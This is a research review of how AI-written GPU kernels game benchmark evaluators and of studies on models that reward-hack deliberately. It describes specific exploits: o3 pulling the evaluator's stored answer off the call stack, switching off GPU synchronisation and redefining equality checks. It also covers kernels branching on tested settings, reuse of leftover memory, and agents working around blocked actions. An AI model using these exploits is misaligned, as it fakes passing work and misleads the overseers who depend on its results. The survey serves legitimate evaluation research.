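The verdict on the kernel's output seems too harsh. Once a running product reaches zero, it stays zero unless a later input is infinite or NaN (not a number), so the output is correct for all finite inputs. The objection from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the judges, was that the kernel would fail on inputs of 1 or more, but the kernel stops on those only if the product has already reached zero.

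The speedup is misleading because it depends on the test inputs. The test multiplied 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1, and the product became too small for FP32 within about 150 steps, so the kernel skipped more than 99% of the multiplications. It might have to do them all if the numbers were close to 1, but Zhang and colleagues timed kernels only on the standard inputs, so its speed on such data is unknown.

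Precision is the most disputed area and the largest category in NVIDIA's count. Zhang and colleagues treat TF32, the faster mode for matrix multiplication, as something practitioners accept. TF32 rounds as coarsely as FP16 but covers a much wider range. FP16 can't hold anything above 65,504, so 300 × 300 overflows. Test inputs between 0 and 1 may never reveal the difference in range.

Lin and colleagues also allow lower precision if the input and output types match and the result meets a tight tolerance. For a fair comparison, the baseline must also have the same choice of formats. Otherwise the measured speedup reflects the choice of format rather than the kernel.

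Huang and colleagues doubt that any test of a kernel in isolation can settle how much error is acceptable. In one of their cases, a generated kernel passed every unit test even though it added numbers in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. The tiny errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of steps of text generation, and the language model using the kernel did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The same kernel might do no harm in a shallower model or one that writes shorter answers.

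Benchmarks also differ on whether a kernel may call existing libraries. After its early experiments, *Kevin* gave no reward to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators. But Zhang and colleagues count a kernel as genuine even though it uses NVIDIA's library for the matrix multiplication and merges only the four steps after it, because it ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch with 16-bit numbers. An engineer would probably use the library too, since NVIDIA has already tuned that multiplication heavily.

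*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, forbids handing the task to an existing library but permits low-level building blocks inside the submitted kernel. Wafer, a company that runs kernel benchmarks, lists "benign shortcuts" as a separate category in its catalogue of exploits.

Strict rules can also penalise legitimate programs. Lin and colleagues forbid running independent operations on several streams at once, an ordinary way to save time, because they can't yet reliably distinguish it from hidden work. They acknowledge that this may prevent some kernels from matching a baseline made with PyTorch's own compiler, but they expect little loss for the heavy computations in language models.

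## How much do reported speedups shrink under stricter tests?

When Zhang and colleagues gave KernelBench a fairer baseline and harder correctness tests, the average speedup of the best of seven models fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. The kernels were the same, so the whole drop comes from the change in evaluator. Most of it comes from the old baseline being too slow, and only a small part from kernels that exploited the evaluator. Sakana's drop from 3.13x to 1.49x, by contrast, came from removing tasks.

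### The same kernels under two evaluators

KernelBench's Level 1 tasks are single operations, Level 2 tasks are short sequences of operations, and Level 3 tasks are complete networks. Zhang and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task and counted its fastest correct kernel. Each attempt was a single response, written without feedback from a compiler or timer. All the kernels ran on NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

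The new baseline is the same PyTorch code with TF32 enabled. The new correctness check also tests each kernel on the held-out inputs that exposed the ReLU kernel (tripled, divided by 100 or negated). A kernel that fails on any version is excluded.

Zhang and colleagues also left out the three Level 2 tasks whose output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had skipped the computation in all three and returned zeros, for speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. These answers are correct, and including them would have raised its Level 2 average from 0.85x to about 0.98x.

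The averages are geometric means over the tasks that a model solved correctly.

| Model | Average speedup over PyTorch with TF32 | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks solved faster than PyTorch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88x | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80x | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61x | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60x | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57x | 94.3% | 40.5% |
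| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48x | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47x | 93.5% | 40.9% |

No model averaged 1x or more on any of the three levels either. Kernels with an average below 1x can still be useful, since GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on more than half of the tasks and an engineer would keep PyTorch for the rest. Suppose a model's kernels run at 2x on one task and 0.4x on another. Their geometric mean is √(2 × 0.4) = 0.89x. If the engineer uses PyTorch for the second task, the mean rises to √(2 × 1) = 1.41x. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published in February 2025, counts a task as 1x when the model's kernel is slower than PyTorch, so its averages can't fall below 1x and aren't comparable with those in the table.

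### Weak baseline or cheating?

To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues scored the kernels with each change alone and with both together. For GPT-5.5 they give these steps:

| | Original evaluator | After one change | After both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 1.37x | 1.17x (held-out tests) | 0.90x |
| Level 2 | 1.67x | 0.88x (TF32 baseline) | 0.85x |

On Level 2, the TF32 baseline alone cut the average speedup by 47%, and the held-out tests cut it by another 3%. TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplication and convolution, which take most of the time in Level 2 tasks. Many Level 1 tasks contain neither, and simple operations such as ReLU are also the easiest to fake. On Level 1, the held-out tests cut the average by 15%, and the baseline still cut it by a further 23%.

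The baseline also affected more tasks than the held-out tests did. Of the 250 tasks, the baseline alone affected 21.2%, the held-out tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. On Level 1, however, the tests alone affected more tasks (26) than the baseline alone (16).

A task counts as affected by the tests if a kernel from any of the seven models passed the original check and failed a new one, and as affected by the baseline only if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more. These percentages are therefore not rates of cheating, and they leave out smaller effects of the baseline.

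Some of the kernels that failed the held-out tests also had ordinary bugs. One GPT-5.5 kernel for group normalisation was accurate to 0.0001 on the standard inputs but off by up to 0.236 on the tripled ones. Zhang and colleagues blame its formula for the variance, which subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. The formula is mathematically correct but can give very inaccurate results when numbers are rounded. For 10,000 and 10,001, the mean of the squares is 100,010,000.5 and the square of the mean is 100,010,000.25. FP32 rounds both to 100,010,000, so the variance comes out as 0 instead of 0.25. Programmers have long made the same mistake because the formula saves a pass over the data.

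A stricter test can even raise the average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 kernels fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. Most of the kernels that failed the tighter limit add up long lists of numbers, where rounding differences build up, and these kernels also tended to be slow. An average over correct kernels is therefore hard to interpret without the share of tasks it covers.

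### The fast kernels that survived

After both changes, 453 kernels were still correct and faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read each kernel's code. Both judges flagged six kernels. The researchers cleared two, which had only hard-coded their array sizes, and called the other four hacks.

Two of the four are the kernels for the hinge loss and the cumulative product described earlier. The third replaces the length of a long vector with a constant. The vector has 32 sections of length 1, so its total length is √32, and the constant is correct unless a section is empty. The fourth starts a recurrent network from zeros where the reference draws random numbers, which saves about 2% of the running time. The starting values hardly affect the output after 512 steps.

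Four of the 453 surviving fast kernels is 0.9%, but the true share of wrong kernels is probably higher. Claude alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Those look like false acceptances too, and would bring the share to 2.6%. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly for how they handle NaN and other edge cases. Counting every flagged kernel except the two that the researchers cleared gives about 10%.

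### Is the new baseline fair?

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models for kernels in BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 but only two or three significant digits. PyTorch uses the chip's fast matrix units for BF16 by default, so the baseline isn't slowed by a disabled setting. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3, but still only 0.90x on Level 1. The speedups came mainly from merging the small steps after a matrix multiplication, which reduces memory reads and writes. These gains are real, but they cover fewer tasks. Only 84.5% of its Level 2 kernels were correct, compared with 99% in FP32, even though the BF16 tolerance was ten times looser.

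In the paper's main example, a multiplication followed by four small steps, GPT-5.5's kernel scored 0.21x against the TF32 baseline and 1.70x in BF16. According to the paper, the score is higher in BF16 because the multiplication takes half as long, so the steps that a kernel can merge make up more of the total time.

The paper's timings don't fit this explanation. The multiplication takes about 0.8 milliseconds with TF32, and the other steps take 0.15. A kernel that used the same multiplication and saved no time on the other steps would take about 0.95 milliseconds, but a score of 0.21x implies about 4.5. A likelier cause is that TF32 was on for the reference and off for the multiplication inside the kernel. Zhang and colleagues do list as a limitation that their baseline penalises models for using NVIDIA's matrix library.

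If that is what happened, 0.88x is too low. A user would switch on TF32 for the whole program, and any kernel that calls PyTorch for its multiplications would speed up along with the baseline. The original 1.67x would still be too high, because it compared kernels that used TF32 with a baseline that did not.

The new baseline is lenient in another respect, because it runs PyTorch in its default "eager" mode, which performs each operation separately. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, merges operations automatically and usually takes one line of code to switch on. In *KernelOPT* (2026), a study of an agent that searches for kernels, the compiler alone achieved speedups over eager mode of 1.22x on Level 1, 1.56x on Level 2 and 1.43x on Level 3. The agent's Level 1 kernels averaged a speedup of 1.72x over eager mode but 1.40x over the compiler.

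GPT-5.5's 1.63x speedup in BF16 is close to the compiler's speedup on Level 2, though the two figures come from different experiments. Zhang and colleagues kept eager mode as the baseline because the compiler fails on some programs and they wanted to correct the existing benchmark rather than replace it. They expect a compiled baseline would widen the gap on Levels 2 and 3.

Agarwal and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's kernels with the fastest of three baselines, including compiled PyTorch, for Level 1 tasks in BF16 on an older chip, the A100. They verified speedups on 22 of 56 tasks. Among those 22, the median speedup was 1.235x and the maximum was 3.06x. Three other claimed speedups disappeared when the researchers timed the kernels again.

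### Bad tasks and wrong kernels

Researchers had been repairing KernelBench since early 2025. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks because their outputs were too close to zero, too uniform or too similar from one random input to the next. METR worried that a program could store an answer and reuse it if the outputs hardly changed. Sakana later built its own filter on METR's criteria.

METR also excluded 17 solutions that used several streams, because it couldn't time them reliably, and one that was far too fast. It suspected that this one had read the reference's answer from leftover memory. METR's post is dated 14 February 2025, six days before Sakana announced kernels with the same flaw.

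On the remaining tasks, plus 14 new ones, METR's agent achieved an average speedup of 1.81x with o3-mini and 2.01x with the best result from any model. METR doesn't give the agent's average on the unfiltered tasks, so readers can't tell from these figures how much the filtering mattered. METR warns that KernelBench is easier than the work of engineers who start from optimised kernels, because it starts from naive PyTorch code.

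Scaling Intelligence Lab later repaired most of the faulty tasks instead of dropping them. It also enlarged the arrays, because dozens of tasks finished within microseconds and the fixed time needed to launch a kernel hid differences in speed between kernels. The ReLU task's runtime rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Speedups measured before this revision are not comparable with those measured after it.

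In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) re-tested correctness but not timing. For each Level 1 task, they had o3-mini look for flaws in three generated kernels and write tests to expose them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on all of Sakana's kernels for those tasks. KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

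That number depends on what a kernel is required to do. Zhu and colleagues fault KernelBench for not testing other array sizes or memory layouts, while Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to write a kernel for one size. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 213 Level 1 kernels that Sakana's archive marked as correct. They found that 43 (20.2%) failed, not counting failures on number formats the kernels were never meant to handle. Of these, 37 failed on other array sizes, and only one gave wrong values at the original size. The sample came from the start of the archive and may not be typical, but it suggests that many of the failures in Zhu and colleagues' tests came from requirements that were not part of KernelBench.

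The result of Shah and Shrestha's main test also depends on the specification. They tested 2,638 kernels that the *Dr. Kernel* project's own evaluator had accepted, and found that 62.1% broke at least one of their rules. KernelBench's original check would have passed 93.7% of them. To rule out disputes about tolerance, they also counted only failures that involve no numerical threshold, which left 39.5%.

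Most of those kernels had returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returns NaN or infinity. Without the check for this, the figure drops to 8.7%. The check matters in training, where a NaN is a sign that something has gone wrong, but many users would never run into the problem.

### Published speedups, timed again

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) re-timed kernels released by the AI CUDA Engineer and *CUDA-L1* projects. For the 132 kernels with both a published and a usable new measurement, the median speedup was 1.28x as published and 1.09x as re-timed. The new measurements used a different chip and different software, and Li and colleagues warn that the gap does not prove the published numbers were too high.

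To check for timing noise, they timed two identical copies of each reference program and discarded the result if the two times differed too much. On their shared machine, this removed 394 of 577 measurements.

Only 22 of the 132 kernels passed the full audit, the strictest in this group. Another 24 failed because they produced wrong outputs, 69 failed because they left the core computation to a ready-made library, and 17 stayed unresolved. The auditors added the library rule themselves, as the original projects had not banned library calls outright. The 22 that passed all came from Sakana's archive, and their median speedup was 1.51x, higher than the published 1.15x.

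### One attempt on one chip

A kernel's speedup can vary widely between chips. *KernelBenchX* (2026) is a benchmark that ran the same kernels on several GPUs, and the share of correct kernels that were slower than eager PyTorch ranged from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20. A typical kernel's speedup on its best chip was 2.15 times its speedup on its worst. Zhang and colleagues tested only on the H200, so their 0.88x result could be noticeably higher or lower on other chips.

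Their models also had no chance to test and improve a kernel, which is central to LLM-guided program search. Results from a single attempt are therefore weak evidence of what such a system can do. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) shows how much a long search can add. Its best kernels averaged an 11.2x speedup over `torch.compile` on 235 problems, measured on NVIDIA's B200.

A search would also be more likely to overfit to the held-out tests. Zhang and colleagues use four fixed versions of each input and warn that a model given feedback on which version its kernel failed could adjust the kernel to pass that version without fixing the underlying bug.

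## Does exploiting the evaluator require a model that intends to cheat?

No, a search that selects programs by score can keep one that exploits the evaluator even if nothing in the process aims to cheat. Training a model on such scores can then teach it to repeat an exploit it first found by chance. But some models also seem to exploit evaluators deliberately, since they describe the exploit accurately and, when asked, agree that the user would not want it.

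### Selecting programs by score

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) ran a very simple search on 22 kernel tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. The kernels were written in Metal, Apple's counterpart to CUDA, and ran on an M1 Pro chip. Gallego ran the search separately with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

The search keeps one kernel at a time. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model sees the best kernel so far and the results of its latest attempt, and writes a new one. The new kernel replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The evaluator runs it in three configurations, which are settings such as the size of a grid, and measures its speed in each as a fraction *f* of the hardware limit, the fastest the chip could possibly go. If all the outputs are correct,

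score = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

and otherwise the score is zero. After the search, Gallego tested the winner on one held-out configuration. Nobody asked the models to game the test. The prompt gave them the scoring rule, and the task descriptions required kernels that read their settings at run time and work for other values too.

In 53 of 65 searches, the winning kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the tested configurations. Sixteen of those 53 (30%) failed on the held-out configuration. Only two gave wrong results. The other 14 were correct but missed the 1.05x mark, so their scores overstated how useful they were.

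Gallego then audited the code to find out why each kernel failed. The audit also covered four kernels that passed the held-out test for a bad reason.

| What the audit found | Kernels | Example | Tested speedup | Held-out speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned only for the tested settings | 9 | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14x | 0.90x |
| Wrong in code that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup argument | 36.5x | wrong result |
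| Method suited only to the tested data or sizes | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sums | 6.87x | 1.02x |
| Benign: no room left to improve | 2 | Opus 4.7, 3D waves | 1.26x | 1.00x |
| Passed with a branch written for the disclosed held-out setting | 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak hash | 10.4x | 15.7x |

The sumcheck task, a step in a cryptographic proof, combines *d* tables of numbers. Every tested configuration had *d* = 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value and left general code for other values, so the held-out case, *d* = 3, ran slower than it had before the search. GPT-5.5 did something similar with the size of a Fourier transform. Its kernel had a speedup of 2.95x on the tested sizes but only 0.23x on a new one.

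A kernel can depend on the tested settings without checking for them. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small table in each thread's private memory. The tested mode uses the routine three times per thread, and the kernel became 2.10 times as fast. The held-out mode uses it 15 times, so the tables no longer fit in the fastest memory, and the speed dropped to 0.34x. The held-out mode never appeared in the model's ten rounds of reasoning.

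The lookup task has code for two number systems, and the search tested only one. In the code for the other, Gemini's kernel used a constant above 9 billion that was off by 5. GPT-5.5 got that constant right, and its kernel kept a 27.2x speedup on the held-out test. Gemini's kernel counts as gamed under Gallego's taxonomy, but the error looks like an ordinary mistake in code that nobody had run.

A program can also overfit to the data without a special branch. The bucket task adds points into thousands of buckets. The points were spread evenly in the tested data, but about 38% of them fell into one bucket in the held-out data. The methods that both Opus and Gemini had chosen slowed down badly on the held-out data.

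The scoring formula can also favour a lopsided kernel. For the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism on a grid, Opus's winner was slower than the starting kernel on both of the larger tested grids, at 0.96x. It won because of the smallest grid, where its speedup must have been about 1.57x:

(1.57 × 0.96 × 0.96)^(1/3) = 1.13

The search worked as specified here. It maximised an average that someone with large grids would not have chosen.

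The audit attributes 11 of the 16 failures to gaming, three to overfitting and two to kernels that had already reached the hardware limit. If the four kernels with branches for a disclosed setting also count as gamed, then 15 of 53 wins, or 28%, were gamed.

### What happened when the held-out setting was hidden

Those four kernels exist because three of the cryptography task descriptions named the held-out setting by mistake. To test the effect of this mistake, Gallego reran all three models on the three tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with mention of the held-out setting removed.

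Four of the nine winners contained a branch for the held-out setting when the descriptions included that setting, and those four branches disappeared when it was removed. A GPT-5.5 kernel for hash chains, which was fast at every length, then contained a new branch, probably because the held-out length of 32 bytes is a published standard that a model can guess.

The effect on held-out speed is much less clear. Seven of nine winners passed with the original descriptions and eight of nine without the disclosure. Gallego emphasises GPT-5.5's result on Kyber, an encryption task in which the held-out setting is a different modulus. But the other two models moved in the opposite direction on the same task:

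| Model | Held-out speedup, setting disclosed | Held-out speedup, setting removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31x | 0.68x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54x | 2.17x |
| Opus 4.7 | wrong result | 2.29x |

It's hard to see how disclosing the setting could have hurt Gemini and Opus, so most of the difference is probably variation between runs. The experiment is decent evidence that disclosure leads to dedicated branches, but weak evidence of how much the leak inflated the held-out results.

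Variation between runs also limits the main result, since there was only one search per model and task, all on one chip. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. Gallego repeated three of the Opus searches. One produced the same good kernel again. The sumcheck search again produced a winner that was slow on the held-out test, at 0.89x, but this time because the model had tuned the arithmetic for one number system and neglected the other. The third search did not reproduce the kernel with the small tables, and none of its candidates beat the starting kernel.

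The grades are also partly a matter of judgement. Claude Fable 5 assigned them, with human review, and a second language model graded 21 kernels without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched exactly for 15 of the 21 kernels, and matched on whether the kernel was gamed or benign for 18.

### Was it selection alone?

Gallego's experiment shows that gaming can happen without an instruction to cheat. But it doesn't isolate the effect of selection pressure, which Gallego concludes was the only cause. The three models' earlier training and their access to the scoring rule could also have contributed. A comparison with kernels written for the same tasks without selection would help separate the effect of selection from these other influences.

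A program search can exploit its evaluator without a language model. GenProg, which had none, "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. Gallego also proves that, under certain assumptions, a search can inflate its score even if it learns only which of two programs scored higher.

A kernel experiment in *Contour* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a pure case of selection. In this system for new AI chips, the search chooses values for a list of options, such as how to divide up a matrix, and a compiler generates the kernel code. When the search stalls, a language model adds a new option to the compiler. Normally the system keeps an option only if it passes a series of correctness and effectiveness checks.

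Gao and colleagues removed these checks to test their effect and ran the system on four workloads. On one, an attention kernel, the language model added an option that skips writing an intermediate result to memory, even though the program reads that result later.

1. The program skips the write, which saves time.
2. It later reads the memory where the result should be.
3. That memory happens to hold valid values already, so the output is correct.
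4. The evaluator accepts the kernel and reports that it is faster.
5. The search selects the option for the final kernel.

When the researchers filled the memory with NaN before running the kernel, NaN appeared in the output. The flaw is much like the one in Sakana's evaluator, where data left in memory made incomplete kernels look correct.

A language model wrote the faulty option, but plain hill climbing selected it. Hill climbing tries small changes and keeps whatever is faster. It doesn't represent what a kernel is for, so it would have kept the option whatever the reason for the missing write. One run per workload is too few to estimate how often such bugs survive, but one case is enough to show that the mechanism exists.

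### Training a model on the score

Unlike search, training changes the model, so its effects carry over to later tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a task, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. If an exploit scores well, the model will produce more exploits like it.

The arithmetic of *Kevin*, the project that trained models to write CUDA kernels, shows how strong this can be. A correct kernel scores

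0.3 + (PyTorch's time / the kernel's time)

and an incorrect one scores 0. A program that just calls PyTorch therefore scores about 1.3. In the simpler of the project's two training methods, the model writes 16 programs per task, and training strengthens or weakens each according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose the task is too hard, so 15 programs fail and one calls PyTorch. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.31, which gives the PyTorch program an advantage of about 3.9. If eight of the 16 programs had scored 1.3, each would have had an advantage of only 1, so a lone exploit on a hard task gets almost four times as much reinforcement. Making the reward smaller wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

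This fits the project's early experiments, in which a 7-billion-parameter model often fell back on the reference implementation. In one variant, the program defined a class with a CUDA kernel and then a second class of the same name that inherited everything from the reference. In Python, the later definition replaces the earlier one, so the kernel never ran.

The researchers switched to a model with 32 billion parameters and gave zero reward to programs containing words that such tricks relied on, including `try` and `pass`. They also ran the candidate before the reference, which fixed KernelBench's leftover-memory flaw. The final model solved 82% of the test tasks, up from 56% before training.

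A well-meant reward can go wrong through the same mechanism, even when most people wouldn't call the result cheating. *Kevin* tried giving partial credit for code that compiled, and the model produced kernels that compiled but didn't necessarily work.

A capable model can still exploit the evaluator. Tehrani and colleagues started from GPT-5, which could already write correct kernels for 43.7% of their test problems, yet its programs used six kinds of exploit to avoid the work. Failing to call a kernel could be a mistake, but calling one that only adds zero or multiplies by one is hard to explain that way.

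Even an exploit that looks disguised doesn't require a plan. Suppose an evaluator rejects programs that never run a kernel. Programs that call PyTorch and also run a pointless kernel will pass, and training will make them more common, as it would any other feature that raises the average reward. The pointless kernel will look like a deliberate disguise whether or not the model represented it as one.

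The same mechanism can explain why so many CUDA-L1 programs did work that the timer didn't measure. Dr. Kernel's "lazy optimization" is a milder version, because the model gets the reward for correctness without attempting the hard part.

### Does training teach models to please the grader?

If training reinforced only particular tricks, fixing the evaluator would make them useless. It would be more worrying if models learned a general rule of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities, without safety training.

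Such a rule is hard to detect, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to please the user behave identically whenever the two agree. Simply telling the model that they disagree doesn't work well either, since it may recognise a test and act accordingly. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They made two copies of the same saved version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents had the preferences the other way round.
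3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

A model that ignored the grader and followed its developers would break the promise more often when it believed that the developers wanted the task finished. The results went the other way, and far more strongly late in training:

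| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to whatever the documents said.

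They also ran the test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and on a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. So learning to cheat on tests seems to make a model more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

This is good evidence that training on scores can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about the score. But it comes from one training run of one model, and the trend varied between evaluations. None of the tasks measured whether the model would exploit a broken timer or leftover memory in a kernel evaluator. A model that acts on such beliefs may still write legitimate kernels if it believes the grader would catch an exploit.

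### Exploits that a model describes as exploits

The best evidence for deliberate exploitation of a kernel evaluator is METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which includes o3's attempts at RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. One task was to write a fast kernel for the prefix sum, in which each output is the sum of all the inputs so far. The evaluator compared the kernel's result with a correct answer computed beforehand.

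One of o3's programs searched the Python call stack, found the evaluator's copy of the answer and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. In a code comment, o3 described the program as an "ultra-fast solution" for the scorer and wrote that it would run a real GPU kernel if it couldn't find the answer.

This program would be very hard to write by accident. A single mistake can leave out a memory write, but this program checks whether it is being scored or used, and does the work only when it is being used. In another run, o3 redefined "equals" in PyTorch so that the comparison with the right answer always returned true.

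METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a separate set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. METR's main suggested explanation is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea of bypassing it in the model's context. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The measured rates are probably too low, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases the other caught.

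After o3 planned the prefix-sum exploit, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" in ten out of ten trials. A model that misunderstood the task would presumably have said yes, and on some other tasks o3 did reliably say that its exploits were what the user wanted. The "no" answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it had considered the user's wishes while planning.

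### Do instructions and warnings help?

If o3 exploited evaluators because the instructions were unclear, clearer instructions should have stopped it. METR tried this on a task that asks for a faster version of a script for fine-tuning a language model. It ran each version of the prompt 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the rates:

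| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help researchers fight Alzheimer's, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, so none of the additions clearly helped.

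A small independent replication on the same task got a more encouraging result. A language model judged the runs and flagged o3 for hacking in all ten runs with the original prompt. Telling o3 that it couldn't copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did rewriting the whole prompt for clarity. But a warning that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification cut the hacking to three runs in ten, and o3 tried real speedups in the other seven. Rewriting the task as a casual request from a colleague brought the hacking back.

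A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, though the evidence comes from one sentence, one task and a judge that had been tried on only a few examples. One explanation is that disqualification would take away a cheating program's score, while a request not to cheat leaves it unchanged. That would fit a model that responds to what earns a score, as in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. Alternatively, the warning may have made the rules seem more serious.

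METR also raises the possibility that o3 treats these tasks as games in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. The prompts about Alzheimer's research and the helpful colleague were meant to rule this out, but o3 may have recognized that they were part of a test. People taking the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who hacked a task the way the models do. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

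o3 is an old model by now, but the behaviour has continued. Rogero lists several cases from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests that they were taking. Studies disagree on whether more capable models do this more often.

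### Can a model's explanation settle the question?

In Gallego's experiment, GPT-5.5 justified a shortcut for grids of width 256 with the words "since the benchmark sizes are already known". This could be an admission that it intended to cheat, because the model used what it knew about the test even though the task description called for a general kernel.

An honest engineer could have written that sentence as easily as a model trying to game the test, since programmers often specialise kernels for the sizes they expect. The kernel still gave correct results on other sizes, and it would suit a user who needed only the listed ones.

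The same is true of some of the branches that Gallego counts as gamed. The description of the Kyber task listed the modulus as "3329 or 8380417", and GPT-5.5 wrote a fast branch for each value. A programmer given that description might well do the same. The branches spoil the held-out test, which no longer measures how the kernel handles an unfamiliar setting, but they reveal little about the model's motives.

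The possible uses of a piece of code are often better evidence of intent than what the model wrote about it. A fast path for width 256 is useful to anyone with a grid of that size, while searching the evaluator's memory for the answer is useful only to someone who is being scored. This test can mislead, since the skipped write in *Contour* was also useless outside the evaluator but may have been a simple bug. The case against o3 is strong because the code, its comments and the answers to METR's question all support the same conclusion.

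A model's stated reasoning can mislead readers about its intent, and so can a lack of stated reasoning. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to mean that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. In separate tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any such reasoning.

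A more direct test would adapt their method to kernels. Researchers could train one copy of GPT-5.5 to believe that the grader times only the listed sizes while users need every size, and another copy to believe that the grader times every size while users need only the listed ones. If the first copy specialised its kernels for the listed sizes and the second didn't, the model would be following the grader at the users' expense.

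A model can also try to cheat where there is nothing to exploit. In one RE-Bench task, o3 often wrote code to read stored answers to a set of programming problems, although no such answers existed. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because it thought training had probably taught o3 to look for them.

The difference matters most after someone repairs the evaluator. Filling the memory with NaN makes the skipped write in *Contour* useless. Hill climbing will then find another exploit only by chance, but a model that is pursuing the score may look for one. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

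## Does the same happen in mathematics and algorithm design?

Yes, but its form depends on what the evaluator can check. An evaluator can check some mathematical objects completely with whole-number arithmetic, so a search can't score well with an invalid one. If the evaluator has to round numbers, or test a continuous condition at a limited number of points, a search can find invalid objects that score well. If it scores a heuristic on sample cases, the answers may all be valid, but the heuristic may do badly on other cases.

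Most of the evidence from mathematics comes from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, in which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short for eight.

### Exact checks

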